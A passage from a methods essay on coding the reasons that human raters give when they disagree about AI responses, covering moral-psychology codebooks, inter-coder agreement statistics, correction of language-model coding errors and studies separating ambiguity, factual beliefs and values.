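The codebook that Hong and colleagues used similarly separates explanations that rely on the wording of the two sentences from those that bring in knowledge of the world. It has no codes for values, because whether one sentence follows from another is rarely a moral question. Codebooks from moral psychology cover values but lack codes for reliance on wording or world knowledge.

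### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people what someone should do in a dilemma and why. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife when the only druggist who has it charges more than he can pay. Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that Kohlberg was mainly interested in the reasoning behind the answer. He sorted this reasoning into six stages. The first centres on avoiding punishment, the second on serving one's own needs and exchanging favours, and the third on winning other people's approval. The fourth centres on law and social order, the fifth on a social contract and individual rights, and the sixth on universal principles.

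Colby and Kohlberg's *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1987) sets out the mature scoring method in two volumes. The second volume contains three interchangeable forms of the scoring system. Elm and Weber (1994), in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, summarise the method's 17 steps. The scorer breaks an interview into separate judgments in steps 1 to 6, matches each one with standard judgments in the manual in steps 7 to 14, and assigns stage scores in steps 15 to 17.

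Kohlberg's team built the manual by what they called bootstrapping. According to Theo Dawson's *Layers of Structure* (Jean Piaget Society, 2001), they started from a theoretical sequence of stages and refined it as they re-interviewed a group of New England schoolboys at four-year intervals. For the manual, they analysed seven sets of these interviews, gave each interview an overall stage after intensive discussion, and used individual answers as examples. Dawson warns that a manual built on an unrepresentative sample can carry a cultural or gender bias. A codebook for AI responses could be biased in the same way if researchers drafted it from the rationales of, say, English-speaking contractors.

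In Kohlberg's system, the consideration a person mentions is content, and the stage depends on how the person reasons about it. Elm and Weber give the example of two people who both mention the law. One wants to maintain social order, which is stage 4 reasoning, while the other is afraid of going to jail, which is stage 2.

In the invented case, a list of considerations would give the same legality code to an objector who writes that the developer could be sued and to another who writes that a society needs laws against prying. Kohlberg's scoring would probably separate them. It would do little to explain why raters disagree about the response, though, because an approver who thinks that the same rules should serve every user could land at stage 4 beside the second objector. The method also relies on an interviewer's follow-up questions, and a two-sentence rationale gives a scorer very little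 to match with the manual.

Sorting reasons into stages also ranks them, which a developer doesn't need to do to find out why raters disagree. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's ranking treats abstract principles as the highest form of moral judgment and, as *The moral justification scale* (2000) puts it, "penalizes those who focus on the interpersonal ramifications" of a decision. A rater who worries about what an accusation would do to the couple might score lower than one who cites a right to privacy, although her reason may be more useful for drafting a principle.

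Kohlberg's student James Rest replaced the interview with a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, on which people rate and rank ready-made statements about a dilemma, so no one has to code their answers. Elm and Weber report that people tend to show more advanced reasoning on this test, since recognising a good reason is easier than producing one. Rest also included statements that sound lofty but mean nothing, and researchers disregard the answers of people who choose too many of them. A project that offers raters a menu of considerations could include similar statements to identify raters who choose options just because they sound respectable.

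### The categories of social domain theory

Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana developed a different approach, social domain theory, which sorts reasons by subject without ranking them. *Two Dimensions of Moral Cognition as Correlates of Different Forms of Participation* defines the theory's three domains. The moral domain covers fairness, rights, harm and welfare. The conventional domain covers social organisation and rules that depend on an authority, and the personal domain covers the self, identity and inner states. The theory holds that people treat breaking a moral rule as more serious than breaking a convention.

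Researchers divide these domains into narrower codes for each study. *Race-Based Humor and Peer Group Dynamics in Adolescence* asked adolescents about racist jokes and the exclusion of a peer. Three research assistants coded moral reasons as concerning either welfare and rights or prejudice, and societal reasons as concerning either how well the group functions or whether the matter is important at all. They scored each category 1 for full use, 0.5 for partial use and 0 for none. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants gave psychological reasons, so the researchers left these out of the analysis. Leaving out rare reasons is sensible when summarising the whole group, but a developer who did so might miss an unforeseen objection.

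In the invented case, "he isn't here to give his side" would be coded as moral, "the guidelines don't allow comments on third parties" as conventional, and "it's her relationship, so it's her decision" as personal. If approvers mostly give personal reasons and objectors mostly give moral ones, they disagree about whether the request is the user's own business. Coding by Kohlberg's stages would not show this difference in values.

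But the domains are so broad that raters who disagree can get the same code. One rater may want to protect the user from a liar, and another may want to protect the partner from a false accusation. Both are concerned with welfare, so a domain code would hide their disagreement. Codes for AI responses should at least record whose welfare the rater has in mind. The domains also have no obvious place for "you can't tell from a few texts whether someone is lying", which is a claim about what the assistant can do and may decide the rater's verdict.

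### Cohen's kappa

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck. If both apply a code to almost every rationale, they will agree on most of them even if neither reads the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 20 rationales mentions the partner's privacy:

| | Coder B applies the code | Coder B withholds it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A applies the code** | 9 | 3 | 12 |
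| **Coder A withholds it** | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 9 + 7 = 16 rationales, so observed agreement is 16/20, or 0.80. To find chance agreement, imagine that each coder applies the code as often as before but at random. Coder A applies it 60 per cent of the time and coder B 50 per cent, so both would apply it in 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of cases. Both would withhold it in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and:

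kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 0.60 means that the coders have covered 60 per cent of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but whether 0.60 is good enough depends on the use. Coder A would report that 12 raters mentioned privacy, and coder B would report 10. If all four disagreements concerned the eight objectors, the coders would disagree about half of the objectors and none of the approvers, but kappa would still be 0.60. A researcher comparing two sides should therefore report agreement separately for each.

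Agreement is also hard to summarise when a code is rare. Suppose that, of 20 rationales, both coders apply a code to one, neither applies it to 17, and each alone applies it to one of the other two. They agree on 90 per cent of the rationales, but chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites a proposal to use another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, for categories this unbalanced, because kappa can be misleadingly low. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 here. Neither figure is a good summary on its own, because the coders agree mostly on rationales in which neither found the consideration. They agree on only one of the three in which either found it, and that count is the most useful when a rare objection could matter a great deal to a drafter.

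A low kappa can also be a reason to drop a code. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of moral dilemmas in a Nicaraguan farming community, two coders labelled comments without seeing the participants' ratings. Kappa was 0.75 both for comments that weighed up lives and for comments that acknowledged a trade-off, but only 0.41 for comments that appealed to a duty or right. The researchers reported only basic frequencies for this last code. Elsewhere they counted a comment only if both coders had applied the code. This cautious rule would leave nine mentions of privacy in the worked example.

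### When coders agree and are wrong

As with raters' verdicts, agreement between coders does not show that they are right. Two coders who applied the code "privacy" whenever they saw the words "his phone" would agree almost perfectly. But they would also apply it to "she can read what she likes on his phone", even though the rater who wrote that was not raising a privacy concern.

Coders can give similar scores while using different criteria. Dawson asked eight expert scorers to think aloud as they assigned developmental stages to passages from interviews. Two used Kohlberg's system and a related one, and six used a system based only on how complex an argument is. The two groups' average scores fell within one full level of each other 97.6 per cent of the time, although the scorers' criteria varied widely. Dawson suggests that the systems share an underlying structure, which may be true,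 but one full level is also a generous margin. The scores alone could not have shown how differently the scorers worked.

Researchers need evidence from outside the coding to test whether a code is valid. They can ask raters whether the codes capture what they meant, or check whether the codes change when they should. *Inclusion of Refugee Peers* offers an example of the second test. Participants explained decisions about including German and Syrian peers. Coders found appeals to morality, such as fairness, 32 times when participants explained their own choices, 6 times when they predicted what their group would do, and 43 times when they said what the group ought to do. A code that only measured how much participants said would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

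### Coding by language models

Language models can code thousands of rationales at little cost, and they can agree with each other almost perfectly. In a study published in November 2026, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 95 explanations and draft a codebook of 14 codes. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 then each applied the codebook to every explanation, and a code counted if at least two of them chose it. Across all the decisions, agreement was 0.96 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for three or more coders. Agreement was at least 0.93 for every code except "general quality", which reached 0.67. Human coders also have trouble with loose categories like this one.

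This is strong evidence that the codebook is clear to these models, but weaker evidence that the codes are right, because shared errors do not lower the models' agreement. If three coders each make mistakes on 10 per cent of decisions independently, a majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote will be wrong on 10 per cent and kappa will be 1. Models that learned from much of the same text probably fall in between. Two of the three coders here also came from one company, so they could outvote the third, and one of them had written the codebook from the same 95 explanations. Park and colleagues do not report using a human coder, whose labels could have revealed shared mistakes.

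Another limit is that the most common code, "aligns with my views", is too broad to help answer the study's main question, however consistently the models apply it. The study mainly aimed to find out whether people prefer an adviser who shares their values or one who recommends the choice those values favour. Coders applied the code to 31 explanations, with a kappa of 0.97, but defined it as matching the participant's "thinking, values, or choices", which covers both preferences.

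Models do not always agree so well. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) used a Qwen model and Claude Sonnet to code posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for claims about a shared identity. The models agreed substantially on whether a post expressed identification with a group and whether it expressed something in common. They agreed only moderately on whether it implied an outsider group and whether it implied a norm, which posts often left unstated. On the final code, which combined all four judgments, kappa was 0.37. The codes are a more likely reason for the lower agreement than the models' coming from different companies, since GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models also came from different companies and agreed closely. Models, like people, can see that an explanation praises warmth more easily than they can work out what a writer left unsaid, so a rater's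 unstated assumptions are difficult to code.

Comparisons with human coders are more informative. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on physics education transcripts that people had already coded. After the researchers tuned the prompts and settings, kappa exceeded 0.6 on three themes and was moderate on a fourth. Much stronger models have since appeared and may do better. But the researchers also found a limitation with constructs that are not specific to physics, which is relevant to moral rationales because they use everyday words in many senses.

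Finer codes are also harder to apply reliably. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025), RoBERTa, an older model used as a benchmark, reached a kappa of 0.75 on major categories but 0.63 on their subdivisions. A developer who codes whose privacy a rater had in mind should expect lower agreement than one who codes only for privacy in general.

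How well a model codes rationales also depends on its instructions. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* recommends work by Dunivin, who rewrites code definitions for models to spell out distinctions that trained people would infer, and asks the model to explain its reasoning before it chooses a label. The paper also notes that many published comparisons omit how the human coders were trained, how they settled disagreements or how well they agreed with each other. Without the human agreement figure, readers can't judge the model's. If two people agree at only 0.60, a model that agrees with one of them at 0.60 may be doing as well as a second person would.

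### Correcting a model's codes

A model's mistakes do most damage when they are more common for one group of raters than for another. Suppose 40 per cent of approvers and 40 per cent of objectors mention the partner's privacy in their rationales. Objectors state the point plainly, so the model misses only 10 per cent of their mentions, but approvers tend to concede it in passing, and the model misses 30 per cent of theirs. The model's codes will then show privacy in 36 per cent of objections and 28 per cent of approvals, and the developer will see a difference in values that does not exist. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) documents a real case in which a model's labels agreed moderately with human labels overall but led to a wrong conclusion about how strongly two features of the texts were related.

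One remedy is to have people code a random sample of, say, 100 rationales from each side. Simply replacing the model's codes with theirs in that sample does not help much. People would find about 40 mentions among the 100 approvals, but the model's count for the other 400 would still be too low, so the overall share would rise only from 28 to about 30 per cent.

It is better to use the sample to estimate the model's error and then correct the whole total. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a family of such methods, including prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

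corrected share = model's share in all rationales + (human share − model's share in the sample)

For the approvers, this gives 28 + (40 − 28) = 40 per cent, and the same calculation raises the objectors' figure from 36 to 40 per cent. A real sample would not match these round numbers exactly. In this example, adding the model's codes to the human codes would cut the typical sampling error for the approvers from about 4.4 percentage points to about 2.9.

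Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, which could test whether citing privacy predicts an objection after controlling for a rater's country or age. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the method gives valid results however biased the model is, provided that the researcher knows each text's chance of being selected for human coding and that no text has a chance of zero. A developer could therefore sample objectors' rationales more heavily than approvers', but could not let coders choose the rationales that look interesting. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, found low bias across 18 text-classification tasks.

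Other refinements aim to get more from the same amount of human work. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* proposes confidence-driven inference, which asks the model how sure it is of each label and uses the answers to decide which texts people should code. *Beyond Hard Labels* recommends keeping the model's probabilities, so that a 55 per cent chance that a rationale mentions privacy is not recorded as the same "yes" as a 98 per cent chance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) addresses the way ordinary error estimates become unreliable when researchers check the results as they go and stop once the results look clear enough.

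These methods correct totals but don't change the labels on individual rationales. In the invented case, the developer should have people code all twenty rationales. On larger projects, she still has to trust the people who code the sample, because the correction treats their codes as the truth. If they count "he can't defend himself" as a point about privacy, the standard correction will move the model's figures towards their mistake. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem of errors by human coders.

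## How can codes separate ambiguity, facts and values?

Once coders have labelled the rationales, a developer can count how many objectors and how many approvers wrote rationales with each code. Each source of a split should produce a different pattern in those counts.

| Source of the split | Where the sides should differ | Where they should match | What should shrink the split |
|---|---|---|---|
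| Ambiguity in the case | What they say happened | What they say matters | Stating the missing detail |
| Ambiguity in the principle | What a term such as "privacy" covers | The events they describe | Defining the term |
| Beliefs about facts | The consequences they predict | Events, terms and priorities | Evidence about the consequences |
| Values | Which consideration comes first | Events, terms and predictions | None of these |

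Raters seldom write that they rank one consideration above another, so developers mostly infer that raters' values differ when they find no other difference. That inference is only safe if the codebook has separate codes for assumptions.

### Six objectors and a phone

Suppose that coders who have not seen the verdicts return these counts for the invented case:

| Code | Objectors (of 8) | Approvers (of 12) | p |
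|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes messages came from his phone | 6 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| Partner's privacy | 5 | 4 | 0.36 |
| User's interests | 3 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Lie detection is unreliable | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the code had no connection with the verdict. There are 38,760 ways to pick six raters out of twenty, and all six are objectors in only 28 of them, so p for the first row is 28/38,760, or about 0.0007. Most of the objectors seem to have had a different case in mind than the approvers did, probably because the description left out how the user got the messages.

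A developer learns more by comparing the codes with one another as well as with the verdict. Suppose all five objectors who mention privacy are among the six who assumed a phone had been searched, and the two who did not assume this don't mention privacy. The five may be objecting to the search, but a developer who looked only at the privacy row might conclude that objectors care somewhat more about privacy.

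Those two objectors wrote that nobody can spot a lie in a few texts. Two approvers wrote the same thing, perhaps because they wanted the assistant to include a warning. The vote may therefore reflect two disputes, a large one about what happened and a small one about whether a shared doubt justifies refusing.

If the diagnosis is right, stating that the partner sent the messages should remove most of the objections. The developer can check this by randomly assigning fresh raters to read either the old description or the new one. Twenty raters per version would be too few, because if eight objected to the old version and two to the new one, which is about what the diagnosis predicts, p would be 0.065. With fifty per version and the same proportions, p would be about 0.001.

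### When both sides raise the same points

Now suppose the case says that he sent her the messages, and the counts come out like this:

| Code | Objectors (of 8) | Approvers (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's privacy | 6 (75%) | 9 (75%) |
| User's interests | 4 (50%) | 6 (50%) |

Knowing whether a rater mentioned either point would not help predict her verdict. The two sides may weigh the considerations differently, but the same table could result if objectors counted any scrutiny as a breach of privacy and approvers counted only disclosure. It could also result if approvers expected the assistant to be good at spotting lies but did not say so.

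Some rationales show which consideration the rater ranked higher. A rater who writes "It's his privacy, but she's the one who has to live with him" puts the woman's interests first, and a coder can record that. If a rationale doesn't show a ranking, the developer has to ask the rater. She should first find out what the rater took privacy to cover and what they expected to happen if the assistant helped, and then ask whether the man's privacy or the woman's interests counted for more.

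If seven of the eight objectors put privacy first and only two of the twelve approvers did, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.005, but the evidence would be weaker than that figure suggests. A rater who has just objected would seem to contradict herself if she said the user's interests counted for more, so her ranking may largely restate her verdict. It would be better to learn her priorities from other requests that set a third party's privacy against the user's interests, such as a parent asking about a teenager's messages. Those requests may still influence her verdict on this one if she sees them first, or she may try to be consistent with that verdict if she sees them afterwards.

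### Errors of inference

In the first table, no approver mentioned the phone. They may have pictured the partner sending the messages. Or they may have pictured the user scrolling through his phone and thought it excusable if he was lying to her, in which case both sides pictured the same events and disagreed about values. The p-value of 0.0007 makes chance an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but it doesn't help to choose between these two readings, because objectors have more reason to mention a searched phone than approvers who think the search unimportant. All twenty raters could have pictured the search, even though six objectors mentioned the phone and no approvers did.

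The follow-up question about where the messages came from would remove much of this doubt. If ten of the twelve approvers answered "she found them on his phone", the diagnosis that the case was unclear would be wrong.

A single rationale can also mix sources. "She must have gone through his phone, and he'll be furious when he finds out" contains an assumption about the case, a prediction and possibly a value. Coders can record all of them without knowing which one led to the verdict. It can also be arguable how to label a single part. Jayaweera and Dorr discuss a remark that a report shows a productive and successful year. Annotators had to decide whether the remark implies that success requires productivity, and their answers depended on how plausible they found that link. Jayaweera and Dorr count this as ambiguity in the text, but coders using another codebook could reasonably classify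 it as a belief about facts.

Words such as "harm" are hard to code because they can express both a factual claim and a value judgement. A rater who writes "This would harm him" may be predicting that the user will leave her partner, or may mean that having a machine analyse his messages wrongs him whatever happens next. Two raters could also agree that she will leave but disagree about whether that harms him or is a fair result of his lying. Coders should record the predicted event separately from whether the rater considers it bad.

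Separating ambiguity, facts and values consistently is hard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort the grading criteria of a medical AI benchmark into factual, procedural and normative. The models' agreement was only about 0.43 (Fleiss' kappa). Claude Sonnet 4.5 classed 91 per cent of the criteria as normative, compared with 71 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

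A long codebook makes false positives more likely. If a developer tests 14 unrelated codes at the usual threshold of 0.05, she has up to a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one difference where none exists. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0036. The phone code easily meets this threshold, but a code assigned to four objectors and no approvers would not, since its p-value is 0.014. When Borgohain and Mariathas compared physicians' disagreement across 26 medical specialties, an overall test found differences (p = 0.005), but none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties remained significant after correction.

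Even a real difference is hard to measure with so few people. Six of the eight objectors mentioned the phone, which is 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 97 per cent. If only two objectors and no approvers had mentioned it, p would have been 0.15. A drafter should still read those two rationales, because they might reveal a gap in the case. But the count would not show that the gap caused the split.

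The verdicts are unstable too. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. If each of the twenty raters had a one-in-four chance of reversing her verdict, a second vote would on average split eleven to nine, and some of the objectors whose reasons the developer had studied would now approve.

Xu and Jurgens point out that people from different groups may interpret ambiguous language in systematically different ways, so a split by age or nationality doesn't prove that values are the source of the disagreement. Raters who grew up sharing passwords with their partners might assume the messages were obtained innocently, while others assume snooping. The developer would see a cultural divide, but adding a sentence that explains how the messages were obtained could narrow it.

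### Supplying the missing detail

A diagnosis becomes more credible if the matching remedy works. Researchers have tested this, but they based their diagnoses on signals other than coded rationales, such as how unsure each rater felt or which causes of disagreement workers ticked on a list.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of sentences that trained annotators had marked as ambiguous. Nine crowd workers judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither (neutral). "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. When it was paired with "The cat was not hit by a car", seven workers chose neutral and two chose contradiction. All nine chose neutral when the researchers replaced "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried", and all nine chose contradiction when they replaced it with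 "I'm sorry to share that".

Agreement on the ambiguous examples, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.12 to 0.67 when they were rewritten. This is strong evidence that ambiguity alone can cause disagreement between people who otherwise judge alike. It does not show how many ordinary disagreements ambiguity causes, because the researchers selected the examples for their ambiguity. The workers had also reviewed the possible readings just before judging the rewritten versions, which may have helped them agree.

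Borgohain and Mariathas studied HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians decide whether an AI system's answer meets a stated criterion. Physicians had already tagged many of the prompts for uncertainty through a separate group process. The graders disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was that the medical evidence was unclear, they disagreed on 13.4 per cent. Perhaps physicians who know that a medical question has no settled answer can still agree that a good response should say so.

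This supports looking for a missing detail before attributing disagreement to values, but nobody tested whether adding the missing context reduced disagreement. The vague prompts may also have differed from the others in ways besides vagueness. The uncertainty tags explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Most cases had two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time.

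### Judgment Sieve

More context will not help raters who understand a case and still disagree, and discussion may not resolve a disagreement if nobody knows what happened. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to measure missing information and disagreement separately, then give each item more context or discussion as needed.

Chen and Zhang had crowd workers rate either how similar two words were or how toxic a Wikipedia comment was. Each worker marked the range of ratings she would accept, rather than a single point on the scale. Chen and Zhang measured ambiguity by the average width of these ranges. They measured disagreement by how little the ranges overlapped, after correcting for the greater overlap expected by chance when ranges are wide. Suppose one worker accepts 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another accepts 0.3 to 0.7. Half of the first range lies inside the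 second. A range as wide as the second would be expected to cover 0.4 of the first by chance, so the pair's agreement is 0.5 minus 0.4, or 0.1 above chance.

To remedy ambiguity, workers saw context, either a sentence using each word or the comment that the toxic-looking one had replied to. To remedy disagreement, other workers deliberated online about an item and wrote a guideline to prevent similar disputes, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Each task had 50 items, and 25 new workers rated them under each condition: no remedy, context, or the added guidelines.

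Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for the most ambiguous tenth of word pairs and by 25.7 per cent for the most ambiguous tenth of comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement among the items with the most disagreement by 22.2 and 11.2 per cent respectively. A tenth of 50 items is only five, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again, which may explain part of these reductions. But remeasurement alone should have made both remedies appear to work on both problems, and the guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, nor did context significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones.

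The evidence for targeting is weaker. Chen and Zhang simulated targeting by taking each item's ratings from the condition its initial scores called for. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not statistically significantly, partly because most items received no remedy. When all items received context, average disagreement rose by 2.06 per cent for word pairs and 3.54 per cent for comments, though neither increase met their significance threshold. Workers who learn what a comment was replying to may discover that they disagree about what counts as toxic.

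The method would probably misclassify the partner's messages. Its measure of ambiguity depends on workers feeling unsure, but the six objectors who pictured a searched phone felt sure of what had happened. They would mark narrow ranges at the disapproving end and the approvers would do the same at the other end, so the case would go to deliberation. A good discussion might expose the mistake, but coding the workers' assumptions would expose it sooner. The category of disagreement is also broad. Chen and Zhang use it for both underspecified instructions, which are a problem of ambiguous principles, and differences of perspective, which are often differences in values, and the two need different remedies.

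### Disputes that discussion did not settle

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied when crowd workers could reach agreement through discussion. Of the 316 people recruited for the main experiment, some judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, and others judged whether a sentence expressed a relation between a person and a place, such as having lived there. The second task had a printed definition.

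Each worker first classified the texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two, and each group discussed the case in an online chat over two rounds. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or declared the case irresolvable. Members also ticked what they thought had caused the disagreement, from a list that included missing context, contradictory evidence, a fuzzy definition and a subjective case. The analysis covered 308 groups, some of which had lost a member.

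Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members blamed subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, a group with a 50 per cent chance of agreeing when no member called the case subjective would have about a 10 per cent chance if every member did. The chance would fall to about 19 per cent for either of the other two causes.

Disputes over personal taste naturally resist argument, but a dispute over a vague definition should be easy to end once someone settles the definition. The workers could argue about what sarcasm meant, but they had no authority to decide it for the task. In the other task, one worker reported that checking the printed definition of "lived in" had made the answer clear. A discussion that fails to resolve a disagreement is therefore weak evidence that raters differ in values, unless someone taking part had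 the power to settle the wording.

The workers' ticks are also imperfect evidence of what caused the disagreement, because the workers made them after the discussion. Some may have called a case subjective because their group was still deadlocked. Ticks made beforehand would avoid this problem but could miss causes that only discussion reveals. Before the discussion, the two tasks did not differ significantly in how many workers expected a fuzzy definition to cause disagreement. Afterwards, 43 per cent chose it in the sarcasm task and 28 per cent in the other task. People may not know that they use a word differently until they hear someone else use it, so they can't be expected to mention the difference in a rationale.

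### Rewriting the principle

To find out whether a principle is unclear, a developer can ask what it permits separately from what the assistant should do. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, built a measure on the first of these questions. Each rater says whether a policy permits a given case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers yes and then no scores 1, one who answers no and then yes scores 0, and anyone who gives the same answer to both scores 0.5. If the average score is m, the conflict over the case is:

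conflict = 4 × m × (1 − m)

Conflict equals 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when the average score, m, is 0.5. It divides exactly into a part from undecided raters and a part from differences between raters. In a panel of twelve 1s and eight 0s, m is 0.6 and conflict is 0.96, all of it between raters. A panel with eight 1s, four 0s and eight scores of 0.5 has the same average and total conflict, but 0.40 of the 0.96 comes from undecided raters. Many readers in the second panel seem unable to tell how the text applies, while those in the first seem able to tell but reach opposite answers.

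The measure does not show why raters reach opposite answers, and some raters may report what they would like the policy to permit. Adding the second question helps. If all twenty raters agree that the privacy principle forbids going through the partner's messages, but twelve think the assistant should do so anyway, the wording is clear and the twelve reject the result. If the raters who approve say the principle permits it and those who object say it doesn't, the wording is the first thing to examine.

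Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 campus speech policies and 20 real controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. They also tried replacing the people with language models playing assigned roles. The scores from the models and the people had a rank correlation of 0.48, which is too low for a developer to do without human raters.

He and colleagues rewrote unclear rules for AI systems. They had one language model apply each rule under 12 strategies of legal interpretation, so that it stood in for 12 readers, and measured how much the judgments varied. One rule required a response to "respect" everyone's privacy and other rights, and they revised it to say that a response must not "infringe upon" them. For this rule, average entropy across 5,000 real conversations fell from 0.345 to 0.096, where 0 means that all the judgments match. It also fell sharply for the other four rules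 they revised.

The new wording may have produced agreement by requiring less of responses. Another rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only forbade promoting or condoning it. An answer that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the revision but arguably not the original. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most thought the revisions that He and colleagues selected did not substantially change the meaning. But nobody tested whether human raters would apply the new rules more consistently.

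*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the contested clauses of a grading guide made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people. The paper recommends using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

Strict definitions can lead human coders to agree on codes that don't match what people ordinarily mean by a concept. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how UCLA researchers classifying violence on television worked hard to get high agreement, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights. A developer could likewise define "privacy" so tightly that twenty raters all apply the definition in the same way, but few of them would recognise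 it as being about privacy.

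## What have studies found when they compared the reasons of people who disagree?

Researchers have usually explained disagreements by studying the material people disagreed about rather than the reasons they gave. The two approaches can lead to different explanations.

### Sorting splits by reading the responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, took the first approach with two datasets from 2024. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of AI responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

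The researchers examined 100 random splits from each dataset and sorted them into ten overlapping categories:

| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
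| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One style of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. But they sorted the disagreements by cause themselves, by reading the requests and responses. When three of them labelled 50 new disagreements each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 respectively. NVIDIA's raters wrote justifications for the related HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe using any rater's reasons.

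This is a particular problem for style categories. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses run to 356 and 53 words. A rater may have chosen the longer answer because it raised a point the shorter one left out, or the shorter one because she agreed that the better gift depends on the recipient's taste. But anyone looking for a cause would notice the length, which is easy to blame because responses often differ in it.

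The categories also mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. In another request, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says there are none. Raters who prefer different responses may disagree about whether mild physical correction harms a pet, or about whether it would be acceptable even if it did no harm.

The mix of causes changes with the requests, too. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict splits and used it to pick the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real conversations. Whether to comply or refuse was an issue in 42 per cent of them, compared with about 5 per cent of the ordinary splits. This is weaker evidence than a vote, because the model only predicted that these requests would divide people. Still, a developer working on hard cases can probably expect fewer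 disputes about length than the table suggests.

The survey by Xu and Jurgens looks beyond the responses for causes of disagreement. It divides them into the data, the task and the annotator, and separates systematic from random variation. Raters could then disagree about length because the instructions didn't say how much detail was wanted, because one rater has a lasting preference for short answers, or because she was rushing at the end of a long session. Only the second is a preference that a developer might want to respect, yet *Diverging Preferences* would put all three in the same category. Xu and Jurgens also find, across more than 110 works, that researchers who build models of disagreement pay too little attention to the data and the task. A developer who relies on such models may attribute disagreement to the raters when a better-written case or instruction would fix it.

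### When researchers guess the reasons

Researchers have coded free-text explanations most fully in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Here too they began by reading the material. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) proposed ten categories in three classes: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits. Because of one such gap, annotators may not know whether to assume that both sentences are about the same event.

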